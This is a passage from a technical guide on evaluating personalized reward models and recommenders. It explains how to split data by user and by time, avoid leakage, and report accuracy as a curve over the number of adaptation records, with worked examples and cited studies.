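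Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013) trained on one group of users and tested on another before Marlin's paper did, in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a 1998 conference paper that went online much later. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023) argues that strong generalization is the better guide to how recommenders perform in practice.

Marlin cared about strong generalization because a service often can't refit its model every time someone rates a film. So "new users" in this test include anyone who joined after the last training run, even if they have since supplied hundreds of records.

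One of the models Marlin compared couldn't be used in the second test because it learns a separate set of numbers for each training user and has no sound way of producing them for anyone else. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (2020) extends this limitation to all methods that encode a representation of each user. That claim is too broad for current reward models, since LoRe and similar methods can add a new user by freezing their shared parts and fitting only that person's weights. If a method has no such step, a developer can still test it with a generic user vector, but the result applies only to k = 0.

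### Finding the people and dividing them

The first step is to find out which records come from the same person. One person may have a work account and a private one, or may have joined a labelling project twice. Suppose 60 people each have two of the company's 1,200 accounts. If the developer randomly assigns 60% of accounts to training and 20% to the test, about 24 of these people's 120 accounts will be in the test group. For about 14 of those 24, the owner's other account will be in training. If the model recognized all 14 owners from their prompts, accuracy at k = 0 would rise from 50% to 51.7%.

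To find duplicate accounts, the developer can compare email addresses, payment details and devices. The developer can also train a classifier to identify a prompt's author, as Patel and colleagues did, using only the training accounts. If it confidently assigns nearly all of a test account's prompts to one training account, the two accounts may belong to the same person. When several people share one account, nothing leaks across the split, but the adaptation records mix different tastes, so the account will gain unusually little from adaptation.

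After merging duplicates, the developer splits the data by person rather than by record. In this example, 720 people go into training, 240 into validation and 240 into the test. Recommender researchers often hold out a smaller share. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses 80% of users for training and 10% for each of the other groups, which is reasonable for datasets with many thousands of users. With only 1,200 users, a 10% test group would have 120 people, and the standard error of the accuracy at k = 9 would be about 1.4 points instead of 1.0.

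Removing people who have few records also changes the result. Cai and colleagues dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, which left 1,287 of the original 1,500, so their scores describe people who finished the task. A company that did the same would remove new users who left after one bad conversation, even though it would particularly like to serve them. If a developer also removes rarely used prompts, the order of the two filters matters. Schnabel found that changing whether users or items were filtered first changed the number of users left in one Amazon dataset by about 22,000. He recommends repeating both filters until every remaining user and item meets the minimum. Reporting how many people each filter removed lets readers see the problem.

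### Fitting everything on the training users

The developer then refits every part of the system that learns from users, using only the 720 people in the training group. These parts include the reward model, user clusters, learned vectors, the average vector for people without records, and any feature selection. If a developer fitted LoRe's shared scoring functions on all 1,200 people and then adapted to the test users, the functions would already reflect those users' choices. Karbalaie and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they ranked features once on pooled data.

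The separation is easy to see in LINEUP, a method described in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026). LINEUP learns a bank of small adjustments to a language model from one group of users. For each person in a separate group, it selects and combines some of these adjustments based on the person's history, then fits just eight numbers while everything else stays frozen.

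A developer testing a method that trains on unlabelled data should keep the answers reserved for scoring out of that data, since a deployed model won't have trained on the answers it is about to judge. For example, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on each user's few comparisons and on a large shared pool of answers with no labels or user names. The model predicts which of the pooled answers each user would like, then trains on its confident predictions.

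To check for leaks, the developer can delete the test users' files and rerun the whole training process with the same random seed. If the clusters, vectors or scoring functions change by more than they usually do between repeated runs, the test users' data was influencing them. This check can't detect a prompt that someone improved by hand after reading test users' conversations, so the developer should set those conversations aside before anyone starts working on prompts.

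### Choosing settings on the validation users

A developer usually tries many settings, such as the number of shared scoring functions or how strongly the model adjusts to each record. The validation users are for choosing among these settings, and the developer should treat each one as a new user, with some records for adaptation and others for scoring. Choosing settings by accuracy on known users could favor a model with many user-specific parameters, which works well with 18 records per person but overfits with three.

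Choosing settings by their scores on the test users makes the final score too high. With 240 test users and a standard error of about one point, the best of 20 equally good settings will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, if the errors are independent. In practice the bias is smaller because all 20 settings are tested on the same users, so one user's odd choices affect every setting's score.

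This bias normally shows up as a lower score for the winning setting on the test users than on the validation users. If the developer used the test users to choose the setting, no fresh group is left to measure the drop. Cai and colleagues say they chose the number of training epochs by "held-out evaluation", but their description of the split doesn't include a separate validation group. If they used the unseen users' scoring records to choose it, their reported accuracy is probably slightly too high.

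### Dividing each test user's conversations

Each test user needs some records for adaptation and others for scoring. In the example, the first three conversations supply up to nine adaptation records, and the last three supply nine scoring records. Each conversation stays whole so that near-duplicate turns can't end up in both sets, which would inflate accuracy as the memorized twins did in the earlier example.

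To detect this problem in real data, the developer can split the same users' records into training and test sets twice, once by whole conversations and once by shuffling individual comparisons. If accuracy is clearly higher with the shuffled split, the model is benefiting from training on comparisons from the same conversations it is tested on.

Adapting on a person's earliest records matches the order in which a real newcomer supplies them, but it can put different subjects in the adaptation and test halves. For example, if most PRISM participants left their controversial conversations until last, the test would measure adaptation to a new subject as well as to a new person. The developer should count the types of conversation in each half before interpreting the score.

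Some researchers divide each person's records by percentage instead. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* gives the model 80% of each test user's interactions and scores it on the other 20%. Someone with ten records then supplies eight for adaptation, while someone with 500 supplies 400, so the average score mixes newcomers with people for whom the model has much more data.

Schnabel also objects to holding out a percentage of each user's items because the number of test items can distort scores. In his simulation, a common measure of ranking quality was about four times as high for users with 20 test items as for users with one, even though the recommendations were equally good. He advises holding out the same number of items from everyone, preferably one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't rise with the number of test records, so a reward-model tester can use all nine scoring records to get a steadier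 estimate for each person.

### Accuracy as a curve over k

One accuracy figure can't describe how well a model works for a new user, because a new user starts with no records and gradually supplies some. The developer should test the model with no adaptation conversations, then with the first one, the first two and all three, always on the same scoring records. In the example, the model again predicts the length that the person chose more often, and picks at random if there is a tie.

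| Adaptation conversations | k | Accuracy | Gain over a model without user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 3 | 73.8% | 23.8 points |
| 2 | 6 | 76.5% | 26.5 points |
| 3 | 9 | 78.8% | 28.8 points |

The first conversation adds 23.8 points and the third adds only 2.3, so a short questionnaire at sign-up would provide most of the benefit. The whole curve also gives a better forecast than its last point alone. If newcomers make 40% of their choices before supplying any records, 30% after one conversation, 20% after two and 10% after three, the company should expect about 65% accuracy for them, rather than the 78.8% reached after three conversations.

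Keeping the scoring records fixed is essential. Breese and colleagues published an early version of this curve by giving recommenders 2, 5 or 10 of each test user's choices, or all but one. They left out anyone who had too few choices for a given test, so the group of test users changed along the curve. The table shows the recommenders' scores for predicting which parts of Microsoft's website people would visit, with higher scores being better. The popularity baseline recommends the most visited pages regardless of the person's history.

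| Choices given to the model | Bayesian network | Popularity baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.95 | 49.14 | 10.81 |
| 5 | 59.84 | 46.91 | 12.93 |
| 10 | 53.92 | 41.14 | 12.78 |
| All but 1 | 66.69 | 49.77 | 16.92 |

The Bayesian network scored lower with ten choices per user than with two, but the baseline, which doesn't use those choices, also fell by eight points. The median visitor had only three choices, so the test with ten included only unusually active people, who were evidently harder to predict. The network's advantage over the baseline grew slightly, so its lower score isn't evidence that more choices make predictions worse. Any tester can check for this problem by scoring a model without user information at each number of choices. Its score should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the scoring records have changed.

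Sui and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test users and their queries fixed while varying the amount of history. In a test of sorting news articles into categories, LINEUP's accuracy was 80.6% with one record and 82.2% with the full history. A model trained on the task without personalization scored 78.3%. That model also lacks LINEUP's shared adjustments, so those adjustments may account for part of the 2.3 points, out of a total gain of 3.9, that separate it from LINEUP with one record. The point at k = 0 should come from the personalized model with an empty history, and the baseline should appear as a separate line.

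The best method can also depend on k. When Breese and colleagues predicted which television programs people watched, a method based on similar viewers scored higher than a Bayesian network with two known choices (39.44 to 34.90). With ten, the network scored higher (47.39 to 43.47), and both differences were statistically significant. Cai and colleagues found something similar for reward models. Methods that put a person's past choices into the model's input did better with few examples, while LoRe improved noticeably only when it had more. If a paper reports results for only one value of k, its best method may therefore be the wrong choice for a product whose users supply a different number of records.

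The shape of the curve can reveal other problems. If the personalized model is far above the baseline at k = 0, either its shared parts are better or information about the test users has leaked. If accuracy falls after the first few records, the model is probably overfitting to them, and a developer could use the non-personalized model until the person has supplied more records. A flat curve means either the method isn't learning from the adaptation records or the test users mostly agree with each other.

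### When several users judge the same answers

Putting different users in training and test doesn't prevent the same items from appearing in both. An item here means a prompt together with the two answers to it. If Ana is in training, Chloe is in the test, and both judged the same item, the model may already have learned which answer Ana preferred.

Suppose that 40% of the scoring records repeat an item that training users judged, and that the model is right on 70% of these and 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 64%, but 60% is the relevant figure for an assistant, which writes new answers for each person. The overlap may raise or lower the measured personalization gain, because a model without user information can also learn which answer most people chose. The developer should score repeated and new items separately to detect the problem.

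Researchers who predict the properties of molecules face the same overlap problem. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well each of 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, stops bacteria from growing. Many of these peptides are slight variations of others. The method links any two peptides that are sufficiently alike, divides the resulting network into tightly linked groups and puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. It then deletes every training peptide still linked to a test peptide.

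With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values, and a linear model's had 0.599. With linked peptides separated, the neural network's correlation was 0.505 and the linear model's was 0.516. The random split made the neural network look clearly better, though it was no better on unfamiliar peptides. Lavertu and colleagues reduced the random split's training data to the same size, so a smaller training set doesn't explain the drop.

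They also grouped the test peptides from one random split by similarity to the nearest training peptide. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for close matches and 0.498 for distant ones. A reward-model tester can likewise group test prompts by similarity to the nearest training prompt. If accuracy falls steeply as similarity falls, average accuracy depends on how many test prompts resemble training prompts.

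### The grid of users and items

There are four kinds of test record, depending on whether the user and the item are known or new. An item is known if at least one training user judged it. The last column of the table assumes a different dataset of the same size, from a labelling project in which each of 1,200 people judged 18 items drawn at random from a shared pool. The developer puts 60% of people and 60% of items in training, 20% of each in validation, and 20% of each in test.

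| Test record | What accuracy on it estimates | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| Known user, known item | How well the model fills in missing labels in an existing dataset | Some of the 36% available for training |
| Known user, new item | How well it serves a current customer who asks something new | 12% |
| New user, known item | How well it predicts a newcomer's answers to a questionnaire that others have completed | 12% |
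| New user, new item | How well it serves a newcomer in ordinary conversation | 4% |

*When Newer is Not Better* defines strong generalization as predicting for new users and existing items. This suits a film service, whose catalogue changes slowly. Schnabel considers new users with new items the final goal, but he settles for new users alone because few existing recommenders can handle both and because new users arrived more often than new items in his data. Nearly every item is new for an assistant, so its developer needs the test in the bottom row of the table.

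Strictly separating both users and items leaves only 36% of the records, or 7,776 of 21,600, for training, because each must pair a training user with a training item. Another 4% are available for validation and 4% for the test. The remaining 56% pair a user from one group with an item from another. Some of these can fill other cells of the grid, but none can be used to train or score a model under the strictest test.

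The test set would contain only 864 records, or 3.6 per test user, which leaves few to split between adaptation and scoring. The developer can take the adaptation records from the same users' judgments of known items, about 11 per user, and keep all 864 for scoring. This imitates a product that gives new users a standard questionnaire and then answers their own questions.

The developer has to delete far fewer records when people mostly write their own prompts. If only a tenth of the training records in the company's data share an item with validation or test users, the developer can delete those 1,296 records and keep the other 11,664. Lavertu and colleagues kept about 8,870 of their 11,059 peptides, a loss of 20%. Dividing the data by linked groups without deleting anything often fails for preference data. If every annotator judged one common prompt, that prompt links the whole dataset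 into a single group.

### Random and dissimilar test users

Results from randomly drawn test users show how well the model will serve more people from the same population, but they are weak evidence of how well it will work after a launch in another country or a different profession. To test for that, a developer can choose test users who are unlike the training users.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of test in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. They used a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the parameters of another network. It reads a description of a user and produces a small set of adjustments to a language model, to personalize the model for someone new without further training. To find dissimilar users, they converted each person's profile into a vector, grouped similar vectors, and reserved small groups that lay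 far from the others. For the other test, they drew people at random from every group in proportion to its size.

Average accuracy on three classification tasks was almost the same for random users (58.0%) and dissimilar users (58.1%), which seems to show that personalization works equally well for both. The table compares the hypernetwork with a model that Tan and colleagues trained on the same tasks without user information. Each cell lists the figure for random users first, then the one for dissimilar users.

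| Task | Without user information | Hypernetwork | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | 51.1% / 56.1% | 58.3% / 57.6% | 7.2 / 1.5 points |
| Categorizing news | 67.0% / 60.0% | 71.6% / 62.4% | 4.6 / 2.4 points |
| Tagging movies | 38.6% / 44.7% | 44.2% / 54.3% | 5.6 / 9.6 points |
| Average | 52.2% / 53.6% | 58.0% / 58.1% | 5.8 / 4.5 points |

The average gain was smaller for dissimilar users, but results varied by task. Most of the gain on citations disappeared, while the gain on movie tags grew. On a fourth task, predicting product ratings from one to five, personalization reduced the average error by only 0.015 for random users and by 0.152 for dissimilar ones. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each news test had only 32 users. But dissimilar users are not always harder to personalize for. A small, isolated group may consist of people with one strong, simple habit,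 such as giving nearly everything five stars, which a model can pick up quickly from their history.

Distance between profiles also doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in taste, since two people can write about unrelated subjects and both like short answers. A developer worried about unfamiliar tastes could instead hold out whole recruitment groups, as Verhoeven and colleagues suggest, or people who often disagree with the majority.

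How different the test users should be from the training users depends on where the company will use the model. Lavertu and colleagues recommend measuring how far production data is from the nearest training example, then choosing a split whose test data is about equally far away. A company could do this with the profiles of people who signed up last month. If these new users are much further from the training users than randomly chosen test users are, the random split makes the test too easy.

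Even ordinary groups of known and new users can differ by chance. Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on choices from Chatbot Arena, with 25 labelled pairs from each known user and 12 from each new one. Its accuracy was 83.0% for known users and 81.0% for new ones. A ready-made reward model that the team hadn't trained on either group fell further, from 80.3% to 76.9%, so PerSPL's accuracy probably dropped because the new users' records were harder to predict, not because the users were new. Running an unchanged model on both groups is an easy way to check for this, and so is repeating the whole split with different people in each group.

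### Fewer users to learn from

Holding people out leaves fewer to train on, which was the sounder part of Little's objection to subject-wise testing. The company tests a model trained on data from 720 people but could train the released model on data from all 1,200, so the test may underestimate the released model's performance.

A learning curve shows how much this matters. The developer keeps the same test users and trains the model on 90, 180, 360 and then 720 people. Suppose accuracy at k = 9 is 70%, 74%, 76% and 77%. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so doubling again to 1,440 people should add about half a point, and going to 1,200 slightly less. The test result is then close to what the released model will achieve. If accuracy had risen by four points at every doubling, the 720-person result would be a poor forecast. If the curve is flat but accuracy is still much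 lower for new users than for known ones, a shortage of training users isn't the reason.

The variety of training users may matter more than their number. When Tan and colleagues increased the share of available users in training from 20% to 100%, performance hardly changed. When they increased the number of user groups in training from 10 to 50, classification F1 for dissimilar users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. A flat learning curve may therefore mean only that the added users resemble those already in training, and recruiting from somewhere else could still help.

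Cross-validation by user makes better use of a small dataset. The company could divide its 1,200 people into ten groups of 120 and train ten models, each on eight groups, with one group for validation and one for testing. Everyone is a test user once, and each model trains on 960 people instead of 720. The developer has to refit the clusters, vectors and scoring functions for each model, because a test user for one model is a training user for most of the others.

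## Building a test for future sessions

A company also needs to know how well its model will predict known users' choices in future conversations. A random within-user split can't measure this, because it may train the model on Ana's choices from June and test it on her choices from March. If her taste changed in April, the training data includes choices from before and after the change, but a released model would have only the earlier choices when a user's taste changes.

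### Records from the same sitting

Records made close together in time also tend to share a topic and a mood. In the worked example, people go against their usual taste in 20% of pairs. Suppose these exceptions fill whole conversations, so that in one out of five the person is in a hurry and wants the opposite length throughout. A model that predicts from their usual taste, and not their mood that day, will get 80% of pairs right on average in later conversations.

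Suppose the company, whose users make three comparisons per conversation, shuffles its records and holds out a fifth for testing. For 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the test records, at least one of the other two comparisons from that conversation is in training. A model that copies that choice is always right on these records and is right 80% of the time on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 99.2%. An assistant can legitimately use the first two choices to predict the third, but the third is never available when it has to predict the first.

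Research on brain-computer interfaces shows how large this effect can be when the person stays the same. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of brain activity from 74 people doing easier and harder versions of a memory task. Classifiers had to identify which version a person was doing from two seconds of recording, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each person's data came in three sets, recorded at different times. The table compares four ways of splitting the data for training and testing.

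| Features the classifier used | Train on the first set, test on the later two | Leave out one set at a time | Ten parts in sequence | Ten parts after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband covariance | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Narrowband covariance | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Power in each frequency band | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Learned spatial filters | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

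The share of each person's recordings used for training also grows from left to right, from a third to two thirds to nine tenths, so leakage doesn't explain the whole rise. But doubling the training data from one set to two added only 3.9 points for the classifier with learned filters. Ignoring the sets when splitting added another 12 points, most of which probably came from training on neighbors of the test recordings. The split also affects which classifier looks best. Learned filters and narrowband covariance were nearly tied when the recordings were split in time order, but learned filters led by more than 10 points after shuffling.

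Schroeder and colleagues also describe an experiment by White and Power, who gave random labels to half the blocks of a recording. Accuracy under a random split didn't fall, so the classifiers must have been recognizing the block.

Brain signals drift for reasons unrelated to taste, such as a sensor slipping, so the numbers don't apply to reward models. But recent records can also be especially informative about people's habits. On LaMP's film-tagging task, a model in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) was right 75.1% of the time when it gave more weight to recent records, and 71.4% of the time when it didn't. The effect was smaller on the task of writing titles for scientific papers.

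### How stable preferences are

*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) accepts random splits if users' preferences are long-term and mostly static. Having users judge the same AI answers more than once can partly show whether their preferences between answers meet that condition. How consistent those repeated judgments are also limits how accurate any model can be.

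Suppose a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability p each time they see the pair. They make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Let d = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain choice. Averaged over pairs, the repeat rate is r = (1 + E[d²])/2 and the highest possible accuracy is A = (1 + E[d])/2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, it follows that

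r ≤ A ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1))/2

The upper limit applies when every pair is equally uncertain, as in the worked example. The lower limit applies when some choices are certain and the rest are coin tosses. The next table shows these limits for the repeated comparisons from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred after three days | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
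| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 73.9% to 84.6% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 58.6% to 70.8% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68.0% to 80.0% |

That study's reward model scored 72.8% on the "much better" pairs, which may be close to the limit. The researchers left the other pairs out of the test because people's choices on them were inconsistent, but an assistant has to handle both kinds. The limits are also rough, since the 73.9% comes from 46 comparisons and could easily be off by 6 or 7 points. When Dong and colleagues measured the room for personalization, they used the repeat rate itself as the limit, which is the cautious end of the range.

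Some judgments about pairs of texts are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. People may find it easier to repeat a judgment of similarity than a preference.

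People's preferences may change over weeks. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about 52 everyday preferences, such as food, risk and work style. Each time, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

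Some of those ratings would probably have changed without the event, because people don't use rating scales consistently. The study also didn't ask people to choose between answers from an assistant. Its results make the worked example's assumption that 10% of users reverse their taste plausible, but they can't confirm the number. For choices about AI output over several months, there is little data beyond the 18 annotators in *DRACULA*.

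### A cutoff for each user or one date for everybody

A time-ordered split can use a separate cutoff for each person or one date for everyone. Suppose Ana uses the assistant from January until March 28, and Ben from March to June. On March 20, a company releases a new phone. Ana asks about it in her last conversation, and Ben asks about it in April and May.

| User | Last conversation held out for each person | One cutoff on March 25 |
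|---|---|---|
| Ana | train on everything before March 28; test on March 28 | train up to March 25; test on March 28 |
| Ben | train on March to May; test on his last conversation in June | train up to March 25; test on everything later |

With a separate cutoff for each user, the model doesn't train on Ana's later choices, but it does train on Ben's from April and May. Those choices show which answers about the phone people like, so the model can use them to predict Ana's choice on March 28. A model released before that date couldn't have done so. A single cutoff date for all users puts all of Ben's later choices in the test. Separate cutoffs cause this problem for any method that learns from all users together, such as LoRe, which learns shared scoring functions. If a developer trains a model on Ana's records alone, a cutoff for Ana is enough.

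Recommender researchers have studied this leak for years. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier count of how 85 papers from leading conferences in 2017 to 2019 split their data. Of these, 53.7% used random splits, 28% held out each user's last interaction, and only 12.3% split at one point in time.

To measure the effect of training on later data, Ji and colleagues took ten years of data from each of four datasets and tested four recommenders on people whose last interaction fell in the fifth year. They first trained each model on data up to the end of that year, then added the later years one at a time. With the later data, the models recommended products that didn't exist yet at the time of the test. Depending on the model and dataset, changes in score ranged from a 38% fall to a rise of nearly 90%, and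 the models' ranking changed too.

Later data can raise or lower a model's score. It helps the model learn which people and products are alike, but it can also lead the model to recommend products that aren't out yet, which can never be correct. The added years also made the training sets larger, from about 18,000 to 114,000 interactions in the Amazon music data, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than from knowledge of the future. Either way, a model released in the fifth year wouldn't have had those interactions. Someone testing a reward model therefore can't assume that a leaky split inflates the score.

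A newer count suggests that practice hasn't improved much. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, examined 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% held out each user's last interactions, while 16% split all users' data at a single date. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because *Time to Split* covers only recommenders that predict a person's next item from a sequence, where holding out the last item is customary. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes splitting at a single date as the closest approximation to real use.

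Gusak and colleagues also measured how much the choice of test affects the ranking of models. Their reference test split the data at one date and had models predict every later interaction from everything before it. They trained three kinds of recommender with about a hundred settings each. Holding out each user's last interaction gave a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 with the reference, so about 15% of pairs of models came out in the opposite order. Testing on one random interaction per user after the common date gave 0.91, or about 5% of pairs. But the best version of each kind of model ranked similarly under the last-interaction test and the reference. A separate cutoff for each user may therefore be adequate for choosing the best kind of model and still give a poor forecast of its accuracy.

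### Setting the cutoff and scoring later sessions

Suppose the company's 1,200 users each have one conversation a month from January to June. With a cutoff at the end of April, 14,400 records fall before it and 7,200 after. The developer trains the model using only what the company knew on April 30.

The cutoff applies to everything built from user data, including memories, summaries, written profiles, clusters and the index used to retrieve old conversations. If the assistant rewrites its summary of Ana after every conversation, the June version already describes her choices in May and June. For a test with an April 30 cutoff, the developer needs the summary saved on that date or has to regenerate it from the earlier conversations. If Ana rated an answer in May that she received in March, the rating counts as May data. If the underlying language model was trained recently, its training data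 may also include events from after the cutoff.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may have leaked test information into its user profiles. The prompt that built each participant's profile also collected 100 of their recent queries, and the test questions came from those. The paper describes no cutoff between the profile and the queries, so a profile could contain something the person revealed in the same conversation as a test question. By contrast, *Less Is Personal* (2026) gives the model only records dated before the item it has to predict.

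Sessions should stay whole, and a conversation still in progress at the cutoff is best left out. Whole sessions can still be too close together in time. In one of the datasets used by Schroeder and colleagues, participants completed all three runs of each difficulty level back to back on the first day. Accuracy was on average 10.1% higher than with sets recorded a week apart, even when the classifier trained on the first set and predicted the later ones. It also had only a third as much training data. An assistant's test can have the same problem, because someone who asks about their taxes on April 30 may continue on May 1. The developer can leave a gap of a few days after the cutoff or score those days separately. Separate scores are useful if the company wants to know how well the model serves users who pick up old conversations.

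The developer then has to decide whether a user's history stops at the cutoff or keeps growing. Gusak and colleagues point out that recommenders in production often stay fixed for a day or a week while each user's history continues to grow. An assistant that updates its memory after every conversation works the same way. To test one, the developer scores it on Ana's May conversation, adds that conversation to her history, and then scores it on her June conversation, without retraining the shared parts. If the company updates profiles only when it retrains the model, Ana's history should stay as it was on April 30.

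A test should count every comparison in a later session, not just the first one after the cutoff. A cutoff usually falls between a person's sessions, so the first item after it tends to begin a new session. In data from a music service, Gusak and colleagues found a median gap of four days before that first item, compared with 14 seconds between interactions overall. Tests that used only first items also agreed less with the reference than tests that used each user's last item after the cutoff.

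Evaluators should then report accuracy by time since the cutoff. In the worked example, if another 4% of users reverse their taste each month and the model keeps its nine old records from each person, accuracy falls from 78.8% to 76.5% after one month, 74.2% after two and 71.9% after three. The average over the three months is 74.2%, but a company that updates every user's history monthly should expect about 76.5%. Each figure should cover the same users, because those who stay for three months may be easier to satisfy than those who leave. Scoring a model without user information on the same records shows whether the questions themselves became harder.

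A single cutoff can fall just before a holiday or a new release of the assistant, so the developer should repeat the test with several cutoffs. With cutoffs at the end of March, April and May, and tests on the months through June, there are three scores for one month after the cutoff, two for two months and one for three. If accuracy is low in June for every cutoff, June was an unusual month. If accuracy falls with time since the cutoff for every cutoff, the users' histories are going out of date. Later cutoffs also give the model longer histories, so a fair comparison uses the same number of recent records per person at every cutoff.

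Choosing settings requires an earlier cutoff inside the training period. For a final test from May onward, the developer could train on January to March, choose the settings that do best on April's validation data, and then retrain on all four months before the test. Without retraining, the model may score much lower. On Amazon beauty products, one recommender's score rose from 0.022 to 0.040 when Gusak and colleagues retrained it with the validation data included.

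Splitting everyone's data at a common date also reduces the number of people in the test. When Gusak and colleagues tested on the last tenth of all interactions, only 10% to 44% of users had any records in that period. A longer test period includes more people but mixes short time gaps with long ones.

### Session order in LaMP and memory benchmarks

LaMP's records come from real people, but its time-based version uses a separate cutoff for each user, according to *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024). The training data can therefore still include other people's records from after a test user's cutoff.

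*LongLaMP* (2024) extends LaMP to longer texts and reports scores for a split by user and a split by time. The next table shows the gain in ROUGE-1 from adding a user's retrieved records to Llama 2 7B's prompt. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with the text the user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writing task | Gain, split by user | Gain, split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 17.8 | 11.6 |
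| Posts on a topic | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Reviews | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.0 | −2.3 |

History helped less in the time-based version of every task. That fits the idea that older records are less useful, but the two versions test different records, so the gap may have other causes.

Most benchmarks for assistants with memory use invented users. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) has 500 questions, each dated after all the sessions in its history. The researchers wrote the facts a question depends on, had language models turn them into conversations, edited these by hand, inserted them at random among unrelated chats, and gave every session a plausible date. This tests whether an assistant can find and update facts in a long history, but it can't show how a person's choices change over time, because the order of the sessions doesn't come from anyone's life.

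*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated personas and up to 60 sessions in each history. The correct answer to each question is the one that suits the persona at that point in the history, and some wrong options reflect outdated preferences. Sessions on the same topic keep their order, but sessions on different topics can go in several orders, and the initial preferences don't overlap between topics. But in real life, a new baby might change what someone wants from recipes, travel plans and work emails at once. The successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), also uses constructed personas whose preferences change between sessions.

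HorizonBench tests such linked changes by simulating 360 users over six months. Li and colleagues used their survey of real people to decide how often a life event should alter several preferences together. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at that point. When a preference has changed, one of the five possible answers fits the old preference. All 25 models tested chose that answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. Some of those errors may be reasonable, because a language model generated the preference changes and real users may change differently. For example, a real person who became a chief executive wouldn't necessarily start wanting blunter advice.

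Some benchmarks use real conversations. *AlpsBench* (2026) has 2,500 of them, with 6 to 249 turns each. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. The test uses real messages, and no chat item relies on anything later than the message it tests. But models derived the profiles from each person's whole conversation, so a tester who uses them to answer an early message has to remove anything drawn from later messages. This is possible because the profiles list the supporting messages for each claim. The reference replies also come from a model, so they don't show which answer the person would have preferred.

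In a random sample of those messages, only 3.4% depended on something from outside the current thread. When one did, the message it depended on was typically about 2,000 messages earlier. If real use of other assistants is similar, average accuracy in later sessions will barely show whether long-term memory works, so the developer should separately score the few records that depend on old sessions. But two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages, so the figure may not hold for other users.

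Simulated choices can also rule out preference change by design. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapt an assistant over ten rounds of comparisons and assume that preferences stay stable over that short time. A simulated user picks between answers by how well they match a fixed reference text, so the user's preferences can't change. This is a reasonable way to study quick adaptation, but the results don't apply to later months.

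### Combining the cutoff with held-out users

A time-ordered split alone doesn't measure how well a model works for new users. In the worked example, the model is right 73.1% of the time in known users' later sessions and 50% of the time for someone who has supplied no records, and no choice of cutoff would reveal the second figure. Holding out users alone doesn't keep later data out of training. Ji and colleagues classify a random split by user as leaky, because the model may learn from other people's June records and then predict a held-out person's choices in March.

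To test both, the company can keep its split of 720 training, 240 validation and 240 test users and add the cutoff at the end of April.

| Group | January to April | May and June |
|---|---|---|
| 720 training users | 8,640 records for training | 4,320 records for scoring known users in later sessions |
| 240 test users | 2,880 records for adaptation | 1,440 records for scoring new users in the same months |

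The model trains only on the upper left cell. Both scores come from the same two months, so a difference between them can't come from the season or from a change to the assistant. Each test user has up to 12 adaptation records, as many as each training user has. The developer can use fewer, or none, to see how the model serves users with little or no history.

To measure the effect of time, the developer can also hold back some of the training users' conversations from before the cutoff and compare accuracy on those with accuracy in May and June, using the same trained model and the same amount of history. A drop in accuracy then reflects changes in what these users want or what they ask about. A model without user information helps distinguish the two, as it does when comparing distances.

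Some users first appear after a common cutoff, and the developer should report their results separately from those of known users. Otherwise the score depends on how fast the company grew in those two months. These newcomers may differ from the randomly chosen test users, who had already joined by January. If the company has just launched in another country, the people who first appear in May are better evidence about its next customers, though each has only a few records by June.

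## Baselines and checks that show where a gain comes from

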